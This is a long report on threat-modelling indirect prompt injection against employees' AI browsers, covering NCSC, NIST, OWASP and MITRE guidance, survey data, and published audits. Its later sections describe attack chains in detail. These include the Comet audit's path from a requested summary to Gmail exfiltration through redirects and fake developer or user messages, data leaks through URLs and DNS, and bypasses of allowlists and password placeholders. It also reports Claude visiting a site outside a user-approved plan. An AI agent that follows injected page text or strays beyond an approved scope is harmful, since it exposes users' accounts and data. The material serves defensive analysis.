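In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post by David C, its technical director for platforms research, that compares prompt injection with database attacks. The post's practical advice follows a standard from the European body ETSI that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems.

David C's most useful rule for a threat model is that once a model can call tools, the impact of an injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. If an AI browser is signed in to company mail, the team should rate the impact as though a stranger were sitting at the employee's computer.

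David C takes another rule that would limit that impact from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An AI browser reading a stranger's comment would have only the stranger's rights and couldn't open the employee's mail, so the attack would fail even if the model followed the comment's instructions. However, the employee couldn't ask for anything that combines a public page with company data, such as checking a supplier's website against an emailed order. An employer also can't impose the rule on a product that has no setting for it.

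David C prefers limits like this, enforced by ordinary software, to methods that try to keep malicious text away from the model. He accepts that marking outside text as data can make an attack harder. He is much more doubtful about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. He also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

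He also recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He reasons that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may give early warning. This is less convincing for an AI browser that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy and the employer's logs may record only the finished attack.

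The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has terms for the attack but has not yet produced controls for it. Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, includes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker can modify something the model will read while it is running, such as a document or web page. This is the only ability the stranger in the example has.

NIST plans to publish the controls as overlays, which are selections from SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, each adapted to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) lists five proposed use cases, two of which are about using AI agents, singly or in groups. ("Super Intelligence" replaced "AI" in the title in October, after an executive order required US agencies to change the term.) NIST released its concept paper in August 2025. More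 than a year later, the only draft overlay on the project's page was an annotated outline for predictive AI, the type companies use to score loan applications.

NIST's plan may eventually suit employers well, because it has separate use cases for organisations that use AI and for developers. Digital Health Insights reports that the single-agent overlay would cover "enterprise copilots" that act within a company's environment. An AI browser only partly fits this description, since it also works on the public web, where the injected text comes from. NIST already publishes procedures for assessing SP 800-53 controls, so a finished overlay could give auditors specific controls to check.

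### How the documents compare

| Document | Names indirect injection? | Treats logged-in sessions? | Addresses an employer that didn't build the agent? | Gives controls that can be tested? | Helps rate the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM list | Yes, under prompt injection | Only as a matter of excess permissions | Partly; its readers include security chiefs | Mitigations that a team would have to turn into tests | Ranks risks for the industry as a whole |
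| OWASP, agentic list | Yes, under ASI01 | Partly, under ASI03 | Mainly for people building or securing agents | Mitigations that a team would have to turn into tests | Same as the LLM list |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes, AML.T0051.001 | Partly, under AML.T0112.000 | Partly; many mitigations apply at deployment | Yes, for example AML.M0030 | Grades the evidence, not likelihood or severity |
| NCSC post | Yes | No | Partly; it speaks to risk owners and buyers | Some, such as fixed limits and logging | Gives a rule for impact but none for likelihood |
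| NIST | Yes, in the taxonomy | No overlay for agents yet | Planned | Planned | Not yet |

The first column is the strongest, but the documents are not independent of each other. OWASP maps its LLM list to ATLAS and to NIST's work, ATLAS cites both, and David C refers to OWASP's ranking. The security company Zenity helped MITRE develop its techniques for agents, and Zenity's co-founder endorsed the LLM list in OWASP's announcement. Demonstrations like the one on Comet separately established that the attack exists, but a team should not treat five documents naming it as five independent reasons to worry about it.

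The last column is the weakest, partly because the likelihood and severity of an attack depend on which employees use an AI browser, what they are signed in to and which public pages they read. The publisher of a general catalogue can't know any of this. The gap on logged-in sessions would be easier to fill. MITRE could add a technique for an attacker who uses a session through the victim's own agent.

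### From a catalogue to a threat in one's own system

A catalogue lists attacks that have worked or could work, while a threat modelling method gives a team steps for working out what could go wrong with a particular system. Even a complete catalogue can leave a team with nothing to act on, because "indirect prompt injection" isn't tied to an owner, asset or location until somebody connects it to a product the company uses. STRIDE has the opposite problem, because it takes a team through its own system but doesn't prompt the team to consider text that a model might follow as instructions.

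MAESTRO, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, is a threat-modelling method, so the questions in the table don't suit it well. It divides an agent system into seven layers, with the model at the bottom and the ecosystem of agents and applications at the top. A team using it looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers, and then rates them by likelihood and impact. Web-page injection should turn up in the cross-layer step, because the text enters with the data the agent fetches and the harm occurs in the services the agent can reach. But a company that bought its AI browser can see inside few of these layers and would have to treat several as a single component.

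Catalogues are most useful for giving people a common language. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, without a shared vocabulary, teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. In an exercise at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, participants wanted to test an assistant that answers questions from retrieved documents. They searched ATLAS for tactics that apply to a system that takes in outside content and acts on it, found AML.T0051.001, and used it to decide what to build and test. The search was quick because they had already described their system in the right terms. A team that described the same assistant as "a chatbot for staff" could easily have looked in a different part of the catalogue.

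In July 2026, MITRE added its own short threat-modelling method to ATLAS as part of AML.M0035, a mitigation about red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission. The team first documents the system's use, users, sensitive data and connected resources, and draws the data flows and trust boundaries. It then describes the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge and resources, uses ATLAS to find relevant techniques, and ranks them by likelihood and severity.

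For an AI browser, the first step is to find out which employees use one, which sites they are signed in to while using it, and where the agent can write. The adversary might be someone who can post on a forum that the company's engineers read, and who wants customer data but knows nothing about the company's network. The company can then turn the catalogue entry into a specific threat to discuss, such as a forum comment that makes an engineer's AI browser copy customer records from the support system into a public reply.

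The team also has to turn the recommended controls into tests. For AML.M0030, it could put a harmless instruction on a web page it owns, sign an AI browser in to a dummy mail account and ask for a summary of the page. The test is whether the agent opens the mail without asking. A second version would delay the instruction until the user's next request. If the agent opens the mail, the control has failed. If it doesn't, the team still has to find out whether a setting blocked the action or the model merely declined it.

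Under AML.M0035, teams should assign each finding to a responsible person, track the fix and retest whenever the system changes. A vendor can change an AI browser by updating its model, without the company doing anything, so retesting has to follow the vendor's releases as well as the company's own.

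## What surveys show about security teams' coverage

No published survey appears to ask whether an organisation's threat model has a written entry for prompt injection, let alone prompt injection from web pages. Some of the available surveys ask how organisations do threat modelling in general, and others ask how worried people are about AI, which security tools they have and whether they test. These answers can narrow down how many teams are likely to have covered the threat, but people often quote them as if they measured coverage directly.

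### How common threat modelling is

The finding that 88% of respondents use STRIDE comes from Threat Modeling Connect, a practitioners' community supported by IriusRisk, which sells threat modelling software. According to IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, more than 60 organisations took part, and most of them combine STRIDE with parts of at least three other methods. Most produce 10 to 100 threat models a year. However, 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management, so executives in many companies would have to ask whether anyone has considered prompt injection. Shostack + Friends Blog adds that 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source of information for finding threats, so whether those organisations identify prompt injection depends heavily on whether their diagrams show the prompt.

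Respondents to Threat Modeling Connect's survey answered more than 50 questions in spring 2025, before the release of Comet or ChatGPT Atlas. In the discussion below *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*, one member counted 73 complete responses and suspected selection bias, because most participants came from the community's followers. People who spend an hour on a questionnaire about threat modelling probably do more of it than their peers. The organisers have since been collecting responses for a 2025–2026 edition.

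Golfdale Consulting surveyed 130 people, mostly in the US, at companies with at least 500 developers for Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025). Threat modelling was a top priority for 77% of them. But of the companies that do it, only 45% repeat it for every release, while 18% do it once a year and 37% only for a product's first release. A third of companies threat model more than three-quarters of their applications. Security Compass recommends automating this work and sells software that does so.

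An AI browser's threat model would quickly go out of date if it were made only at first release. In addition, the Security Compass figures are about software that companies develop themselves. A company could threat model every application it builds and never look at the AI browser its sales staff downloaded.

*SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025), published by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, reports that 36.9% of organisations had a formal, documented process for threat models and 34.5% had an informal one. These figures are easy to misread because the 489 respondents work in cyber threat intelligence, which means studying attackers and warning an organisation about them. In that field, a threat model is mainly an account of who is likely to attack and how, so a team can have a good one without examining the design of a particular product. Of the respondents,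 191 worked for companies that sell cybersecurity services. The 2026 edition had 401 respondents, but its announcement, *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (SANS Institute, 2026), gives no new figure for threat modelling.

Academic researchers use "threat model" differently again, to mean their assumptions about what an attacker knows and can reach. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI with how 271 industrial practitioners used AI. It found that all six attacks were applicable in practice, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information that real attackers seldom have. This criticism applies less to web-page injection, where the attacker may need only an account on a public forum.

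Some teams also do threat modelling without leaving much of a record. In *Threat modeling is very formal*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues found that almost all the open-source developers they studied did it ad hoc, because this was easy and flexible and took little extra effort. Such a developer may have thought carefully about prompt injection without writing an entry that anyone could count.

### Concern about agents and about prompt injection

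Only one of these surveys, NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), gives a figure for concern about prompt injection itself. When asked "Which AI agent risks worry you the most?", 58% of respondents chose it. NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, surveyed about 160 security and data leaders in August and September 2025.

NeuralTrust's 58% for prompt injection is not far above the average of about 50% for the six risks in its survey. Respondents could choose more than one risk, and the percentages add up to 303%, so they chose three on average. Prompt injection came second to data leakage, at 62%. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security teams in a survey by the technical publisher O'Reilly worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI phishing and other attacks.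 But data leakage and prompt injection overlap, since an attacker may use an injection to make an agent leak data. In a company's logs, a hijacked AI browser posting company mail could look exactly like an employee leaking it.

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) has the highest figure for concern, 92%, but this is for AI agents in general. Darktrace, a security company, worked with AimPoint Group to survey 1,540 cybersecurity leaders and practitioners in 14 countries in October and November 2025. They asked how concerned respondents were about "the security implications" of several AI technologies, a phrase that could cover anything from leaked data to faulty code.

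The 92% must also include many people who were only slightly concerned. Darktrace's breakdown covers three kinds of AI technology, and no more than 77% of respondents were extremely, very or moderately concerned about any one of them. When respondents chose specific concerns about AI, 61% chose exposure of sensitive data. Prompt injection is not among the eight concerns Darktrace lists. The closest is "model integrity risks", such as poisoned training data, at 34%.

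PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July 2026. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026) reports that half of the security and technology executives surveyed put attacks on AI systems among their top five gaps in preparedness, ahead of every other threat. This is good evidence that executives feel unready for attacks on AI, but the category is too broad to show whether they were thinking of hostile web pages.

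Even a precise measure of concern about prompt injection would not reliably show whether an organisation's threat model covers it. An executive may worry after reading a news story and do nothing, while a team that has added prompt injection to its threat model and limited the agent's access may worry less as a result.

### Tools and controls

The lowest figure for protection against prompt injection is from BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), in which 16% of respondents had prompt injection detection in use. Another 27% were piloting it, 44% had it "on radar", and 13% considered it not applicable. These results cover only 70 of the 302 security leaders surveyed in March 2026 by BCG, a consultancy, and GLG, which connects clients with industry experts. The question was which capabilities the organisation was "actively applying to secure AI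 systems, AI agents, or non-human identities".

The 16% is therefore 11 people. Even if the 70 were a random sample of companies, the true share could plausibly be from about 9% to 26%. BCG's article about the survey gives the result as "less than 20%" and describes a survey of approximately 300 leaders, without mentioning the smaller base. The article also links heavier use of AI security controls to less harm from AI threats. This link comes from comparing 18 respondents with many controls to 26 with few, and companies with many controls may well also have bigger security teams.

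In a survey VentureBeat reported in December 2025, a higher share of organisations, 34.7%, had "purchased and implemented dedicated solutions for prompt filtering and abuse detection". VentureBeat gives the sample as 100 technical decision-makers, which can't produce 34.7% unless the answers were weighted or some people skipped the question (34 out of 98 is 34.7%). VentureBeat overstates the result when it describes nearly two-thirds of organisations as operating without dedicated protections, because the remaining 65.3% includes people who couldn't say whether their organisation had such a product.

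Two other surveys found rates in the same range. Darktrace found that 34% had "prompt filtering or other input/output controls", which could include simple checks for sensitive words. NeuralTrust found that 27% had prompt injection filtering, but 46% of its respondents had not started adopting agents, and most of those companies had little reason to buy a filter. If every company with a filter also had agents, half of the companies with agents had a filter.

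A company's filter may also not cover AI browsers. The company might have bought it to check customers' messages to the chatbot on its website. When an employee's AI browser opens a forum, the page text goes from the browser to the vendor's model and may never pass through that filter. The company could truthfully answer yes to VentureBeat's question and still have no protection against the attack.

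A company without a dedicated AI security product may still be protected, because it can use tools it already has. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with their existing general-purpose tools and processes, followed by security features from AI and cloud providers, controls built in-house, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. A company that uses its existing software controls to keep AI browsers off its computers, as Gartner recommended according to Alger (2025), would have no dedicated filter but much less exposure.

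Companies appear to rely less on strict permissions, which would limit the damage from an injection, than on other controls. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, but when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least popular option. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, although a successful injection gets past them.

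Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, thinks the reason is that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful. He says companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do.

### Testing and monitoring

A test gives better evidence than a purchase, because a test can show that a control doesn't work. Check Point's *2026 Cloud Security Report*, as reported by TechInformed, found that 56% of organisations either had no formal security testing process for generative AI applications or tested only ad hoc. Cybersecurity Insiders, a research publisher, surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals for the report in early 2026. The 56% figure doesn't separate organisations that never test from those that test occasionally, and it doesn't cover what the others test. A bank, for example,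 could attack its customer chatbot every week without testing how an employee's AI browser handles a malicious page.

In Check Point's survey, only 22% of respondents rated their current web application firewalls effective against prompt injection. These firewalls inspect incoming traffic to a company's own websites and APIs, so they are relevant to a company that runs a chatbot. A page that an employee's AI browser fetches from someone else's site would not normally pass through them.

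Fewer companies do more demanding tests such as red teaming for agents, which 19% had in NeuralTrust's survey. Neither NeuralTrust nor TechInformed reports whether any company tested for prompt injection using web pages.

Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 1,253 professionals for its *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026), which the security company Netskope supported. Only 9% said they could reliably prevent a risky AI-driven action, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it happened. Another 24% said they could prevent some actions, 35% would find out from logs afterwards, and 32% had no visibility into agents' actions.

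Cybersecurity Insiders conclude that fewer than one in ten organisations running agents can stop one in time. But the percentages appear to cover all respondents, including the 34% who only had agents in experiments and the 10% who prohibited them. Companies that ban agents have little reason to install a way of interrupting them, so the share could be higher among companies that actually use agents. It is more worrying for web-page injection that 40% had given AI tools or agents write access to email, which attackers could use to send out stolen data.

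Many companies would struggle to investigate an attack. In a Palo Alto Networks cloud security survey, 40% of organisations had at some point been unable to reconstruct what an AI agent did, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). The share was 46% in the financial sector. One likely reason is that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens. This is the repudiation problem from the STRIDE analysis, but in software development instead of an AI browser.

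Answers about monitoring also depend heavily on the wording, and broad questions can make companies look better prepared. Help Net Security reports that in the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### The missing question about written entries

The main surveys of AI security compare as follows:

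| Survey | Concern | Tool or control | Testing | Written threat-model entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | No result for prompt injection | 16% have prompt injection detection in use | No result | No result |
| VentureBeat | No result | 34.7% bought a dedicated product | No result | No result |
| Check Point, reported by TechInformed | No result for prompt injection | 17% have broadly deployed runtime controls | 56% have no formal process or test only ad hoc | No result |
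| Darktrace | 92%, about agents in general | 34% have prompt filtering or similar | No result | No result |
| Netskope, by Cybersecurity Insiders | No result for prompt injection | 9% can reliably stop a risky action beforehand | No result | No result |
| NeuralTrust | 58%, about prompt injection | 27% have prompt injection filtering | 19% do red teaming | No result |

Some of the reports use the term "threat model", but only in passing. Cybersecurity Insiders write that the security architecture companies are paying for "still reflects a pre-AI threat model", and VentureBeat writes that OpenAI's announcement about Atlas "doesn't change the threat model; it validates it". Neither backs this up with a question about respondents' own threat models.

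The survey questions that come closest to prompt injection are about AI policies. Among Darktrace's respondents, 37% had a formal policy on the safe use of AI, down from 45% the year before. In Check Point's survey, 45% had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them. A company could have a policy on which AI tools employees may use without having worked out how a prompt injection in a forum comment might give an attacker access to the company's email.

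Fewer companies probably have an entry in their threat models for AI browsers than for the agents they build. Formal threat modelling mostly covers a company's own software, and a team can't write an entry for a tool it doesn't know about. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the previous 12 months. In Check Point's survey, only 11% of organisations had software on employees' devices that could detect and control unauthorised AI applications or browser-based tools. This evidence is indirect, and it applies less to companies that control which browsers employees can install. In Darktrace's survey, 27% used an enterprise browser, which the employer manages, to protect against the risks of generative AI.

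A better survey would cover whether the organisation's threat model has a written entry for text on a web page making an AI agent act against its user and, if so, who owns the entry and when that person last revised it. It would also cover whether employees use AI browsers, so that a company that has blocked them isn't counted as having overlooked them.

### Sponsors and respondents

Many of these surveys come from companies that sell AI security, and the recommendations tend to match those companies' products. NeuralTrust advises readers to deploy an "Agent Firewall". The Netskope-supported report recommends blocking risky actions as they happen, the kind of control Netskope provides. In research commissioned by the security company Zenity, the Cloud Security Alliance found in April 2026 that only 16% of organisations were highly confident of detecting threats specific to agents.

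A sponsor's interests probably affect which questions a survey includes, though they don't make its figures wrong. A company that sells filters has good reason to ask how many organisations lack one, and much less reason to ask about a document organisations can write themselves. IriusRisk and Security Compass sell threat modelling software, so they have a stronger incentive than most to ask about written entries for AI agents.

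NeuralTrust's report needs particular care because its figures conflict. In the summary, 72% of organisations have implemented or are scaling agents. In the detailed results, only 54% had agents in production (10%), were scaling them across departments (4%) or were running pilots (40%). The report also attributes 68% of agent-related incidents to prompt injection and labels the chart as covering 164 respondents. But only 32 of them (19.5%) had experienced any incident, so the 68% can describe at most about 22 organisations.

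Larger samples don't correct for who chooses to respond. Cybersecurity Insiders reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for its 1,253 respondents. This covers only chance variation in a random sample, not the greater likelihood that people already worried about AI security will complete a survey on it. NeuralTrust, Darktrace and Security Compass also focused on larger organisations, so their results are a poor guide to a firm of 50 people with no security team.

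### What interviews add

Interviews could show what teams do in practice, but recent interview studies have focused on other subjects. The most relevant, *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026. They were asked what they used AI agents for, how well they understood the agents' actions on their computers, and how they responded when an agent asked for permission. Their answers matter for any threat-model entry that relies on human approval. However, the participants were agent users, and a security team would still have to decide which actions need approval.

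Other studies come closer to security teams but do not ask about this threat. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews about the use of language models in security operations centres, with 25 people who work in these teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews in which 27 senior leaders discussed employees' informal use of AI in critical infrastructure, which is one way an AI browser could enter a company without a threat model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners about how they build, evaluate and deploy agents.

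Organisations can use *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) to assess their own threat modelling, but the study came too early to cover AI browsers such as Comet, which was released almost a year later.

Interviews also share a weakness with surveys in that one person answers for a whole organisation. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), which interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, cautions that such accounts may not describe practice across a large organisation, because tools and habits vary between units. A security chief may sincerely report that the company has covered prompt injection because one product team has an entry for its chatbot. A researcher would need to read the threat model to find out whether it also covers AI browsers.

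## Threat models and audits published for real AI browsers

Companies seldom publish their threat models. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that makes them for clients, called them one of its most popular "but rarely published" report types in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*. A few threat models and audits of AI browsers are public, and nearly all come from consultancies, academic researchers and a web standards body. Some worked for a company that builds an AI browser, and others examined such products from outside. Hardly any took the perspective of an employer whose staff use one.

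### From a request for a summary to stolen mail

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before its launch. Trail of Bits did the work in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

The Trail of Bits testers first built a threat model using the company's own method, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), which it developed from a Mozilla procedure for assessing single components (Trail of Bits, 2025). In TRAIL, a team lists a system's components and draws a trust boundary wherever a security control guards, or should guard, a connection between two of them. Components with the same boundaries form a trust zone. The team then identifies who might misuse each connection and writes threat scenarios, each describing an adversary exploiting one connection across one boundary. A lightweight model ends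 with these scenarios, while in a comprehensive one the team also combines and investigates them, rates their severity and difficulty, and recommends fixes.

The words "or ought to" matter for an AI browser because there is often no control between a page's text and the model's prompt. A team that drew boundaries only where controls already exist would leave out the one between page and prompt.

The testers' threat model for Comet had two primary trust zones. The user's computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers hosted the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones by letting it fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browsing history. The testers saw that an attacker who could steer these tools might take private data out of logged-in accounts, and they designed attacks to test this.

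Every attack began with a user asking for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and ended with the user's Gmail messages on the attacker's server. In four of the five attacks, the data took roughly this path:

1. The assistant reads the page, which directs it to fetch more pages before it finishes the summary.
2. One of the new addresses is on the attacker's site but redirects to Gmail, where the user is signed in.
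3. The assistant treats the mail as part of the material it has to collect.
4. It sends everything it has collected to another address on the attacker's site.

The redirect in step 2 could defeat a simple control that checks only the address the agent requests, because that address is the attacker's site, not Gmail. The control also has to check where the browser ends up.

To make the assistant cooperate, the testers presented their orders as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a message from the developer, or a message from the user. The last two rely on the confusion of a text's style with its source, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured. In one attack, the first page contained the user's supposed permission to share personal information, and a second page exploited it. A filter that judges each page separately might be less likely to flag either one.

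One of the attacks worked only because the testers had made spelling mistakes in it. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant identified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. The result surprised them, and it is a good reason to distrust a single test, because a team that had tried only the corrected version would have recorded a pass.

Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says in the post that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that the threat modelling framework now informs its testing. Trail of Bits doesn't list the fixes and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications. An employer can't tell from the audit alone which control now blocks the path to Gmail, or whether it is a fixed limit or further training of the model.

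Researchers soon found other ways to attack Comet. Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* dates Brave's first finding to a month after Comet's debut. Chaikin and Sahib reported then that Comet still passed page text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. In October 2025 they disclosed another attack, described in PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. They hid text in an image using faint colours, and Comet's text recognition extracted it from a screenshot. These findings don't contradict Polley, who may have meant the particular attacks in the audit, but they suggest that Perplexity had blocked some attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

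### Four zones and four violations

The two zones in the Comet audit don't separate one website from another, although the attacks depended on moving data between sites. Trail of Bits also published a more general model that does, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026). That model draws on assessments of several AI browsers, which Trail of Bits doesn't name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure of the flaws.

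The model has four trust zones:

- The **chat context** is the part of the agent on the user's side, including the conversation history.
- **Third-party servers** are the agent's remote parts, mainly the language model when another company runs it.
- **Browsing origins** are the websites the user deals with. Each one is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The **external network** is the wider internet, including attackers' websites and documents.

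Trail of Bits then defines four violations by the direction in which data crosses between zones:

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads an attacker's page or PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a browsing origin enters the chat context | The agent opens the user's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes something in a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to an account |
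| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context goes into an outside request | The agent opens a web address that contains the data |

An AI browser does all of these things in ordinary use, and the serious harm comes from combining them. For example, summarising any public page brings untrusted text into the chat, and answering a question about email brings in private data.

**False answers** require only INJECTION. The testers put injected text in a public note on GitHub and in a PDF. The agent then told users that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommended a fictitious company. The injected text also controlled how the agent described the document, so a user who asked for a summary would see something innocent. Keeping the agent out of company accounts doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't use any. An employee comparing suppliers could still get a recommendation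 that one of them had planted.

**Leaked chats** combine INJECTION with CTX_OUT. The agent opens a web address that contains text from the conversation, and the attacker reads the text from the request. Limiting the agent to approved websites did not reliably stop this. The testers also got data out through DNS lookups and through unusual search terms that a site owner can monitor. A team should therefore be cautious about marking CTX_OUT as closed.

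**Cross-site theft** adds CTX_IN. The injected text makes the agent visit a service where the user is logged in. The browser automatically supplies the user's cookies, and the agent sends the attacker what it finds. Trail of Bits compares this to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which one website makes the browser send a request to another in the user's name. In a variant, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and leaked it.

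Data theft can also happen within one site. The testers sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent leaked contact names or pieces of other messages. Trail of Bits lists only INJECTION and CTX_OUT for this attack, presumably because the user's request had already brought the private page into the chat. It warns that the same attack could work on Slack and LinkedIn. For an employer, a message from an outsider is therefore untrusted even inside a company tool.

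REV_CTX_IN covers harm that doesn't require any data to leave. In one test, a page contained a link that logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then type confidential information into that account, believing it was their own. In another, the agent filled the user's browsing history with unwanted sites, which could include illegal ones. This could mislead an employer that relies on browsing history in a disciplinary case.

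Trail of Bits' examples of REV_CTX_IN are fairly narrow, but its definition also fits an agent that adds a forwarding rule to a mail account or deletes a customer record. An attacker who can change a setting may not need to read anything. Participants in a November 2025 W3C session made a similar point when they objected to describing the danger only as access to private data (W3C, *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model*, 2025).

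The main advantage over STRIDE, which missed this step in the earlier analysis, is that this model names INJECTION separately. In this model, the attack in which a forum comment makes an agent post company mail in a reply is INJECTION, followed by CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. Each TRAIL scenario covers one crossing, so a team following TRAIL would still have to connect the three steps. A lightweight model could list them as separate scenarios, none of which looks especially serious.

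Trail of Bits also found that many AI browsers ran on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that were weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could use an injection to steer the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw and takes over the browser. This is one of the few findings that an employer can check without the vendor's help, by comparing version numbers. Only vendors can carry out the consultancy's main proposal, which is to extend the same-origin policy to agents.

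### Safeguards that did not hold

Two other analyses go into more detail about one product each, and both found safeguards that offered less protection than their descriptions suggested.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* examines Anthropic's extension soon after the beta opened to all paying subscribers on 18 December 2025. Zenity Labs divides the extension into a background program that coordinates the agent, scripts it adds to web pages, a side panel for the user, and a connection to Anthropic's servers, and treats each as a separate trust boundary. By 7 January, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, had issued *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI* (2026), a warning based on Zenity Labs' work.

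At the time, the extension always worked in the user's logged-in sessions, and users could not turn this off. It also had developer tools that could list a page's network requests, read its error messages and run JavaScript on it. Zenity Labs points out that the addresses in those requests can contain login tokens and session identifiers. A team listing assets for its threat model would probably include the email an employee can see but could easily miss secrets that the page never displays.

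The safeguard was a mode in which Claude proposed a plan, including the sites it expected to visit, and the user approved it before Claude acted. Zenity Labs asked for a summary of a page and approved a simple plan, but Claude also opened Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. The visit was harmless and involved no attack, but the extension had not held Claude to the approved list. A team whose threat model relies on plan approval needs to know whether software enforces the plan or leaves the model to follow it. Zenity Labs also expects users to tire of approving plans and switch to the mode without them.

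This post contains no working injection, and Zenity sells security for AI agents. Anthropic may have changed any of these product details before the general release in August 2026, but the list of risks should stay relevant for longer. Besides injection and data theft, the list includes destructive actions, impersonation of the user, and lateral movement, which means going from one compromised system to others. Lateral movement may be hard for an ordinary intruder, but an agent in a cloud engineer's browser only has to open another tab. The same injected comment could therefore do far more damage in that engineer's browser, or a finance director's, than in a trainee's.

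The other study, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* by Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025), examines Browser Use, an open-source agent that controls a web browser. The researchers could read its source code, which outsiders can't do with Comet. They found two serious vulnerabilities, both involving features meant to protect the user.

One feature let the user limit the agent to a list of approved websites. The code misread web addresses that had login details in front of the site's name, so an address could pass as an approved site but lead elsewhere, including to services on the user's own network. Mudryi and colleagues rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and called the list the project's only security mechanism. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45. It was an ordinary programming error, so a model better at resisting injection would not have removed it.

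The other feature hid passwords from the language model by showing it placeholders, which the software replaced with the real values when the agent acted. In the researchers' demonstration, a user asked the agent to read the issues in a GitHub project. Text in one issue told the agent to visit an attacker's page and submit the placeholders there, which would make the software send the attacker the real passwords. To prevent this, the software would have had to limit each password to the site it belonged to.

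Mudryi and colleagues rated the password problem 8.8. They demonstrated it with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, and gave no success rate, so their result doesn't show how often the attack would work today. They attribute the problem partly to Browser Use placing page text at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give text more weight. An employer could not find this out about a closed product.

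They also used the seven layers of MAESTRO to list about thirty threats to browsing agents, and rated each by combining its estimated likelihood with its impact. They rated prompt injection as critical, which few people would dispute, and an agent stuck in an endless loop as high. The second rating makes sense for a company running hundreds of agents and paying for their computing. For an employer with a fixed subscription, a loop may only mean that somebody has to restart a task.

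Another of their critical threats deserves more attention from employers. An agent's logs may include screenshots, and their example is a banking page, with the card number filled in, that every engineer with access to the monitoring system can see. A team that keeps detailed logs, as MITRE and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advise, should therefore add the logs to its list of assets and decide who may read them.

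### Who counts as an attacker

People at W3C have been trying to produce a shared threat model. *Work Item* (Onofri, 2025), from June, lists four situations to consider: web pages that call AI functions in the browser, AI extensions, agents that use a browser, and agents that communicate through their own protocols. In September, Onofri (2025) wrote that he had started a separate threat model for AI agents on the web, and he presented the approach in a talk that month.

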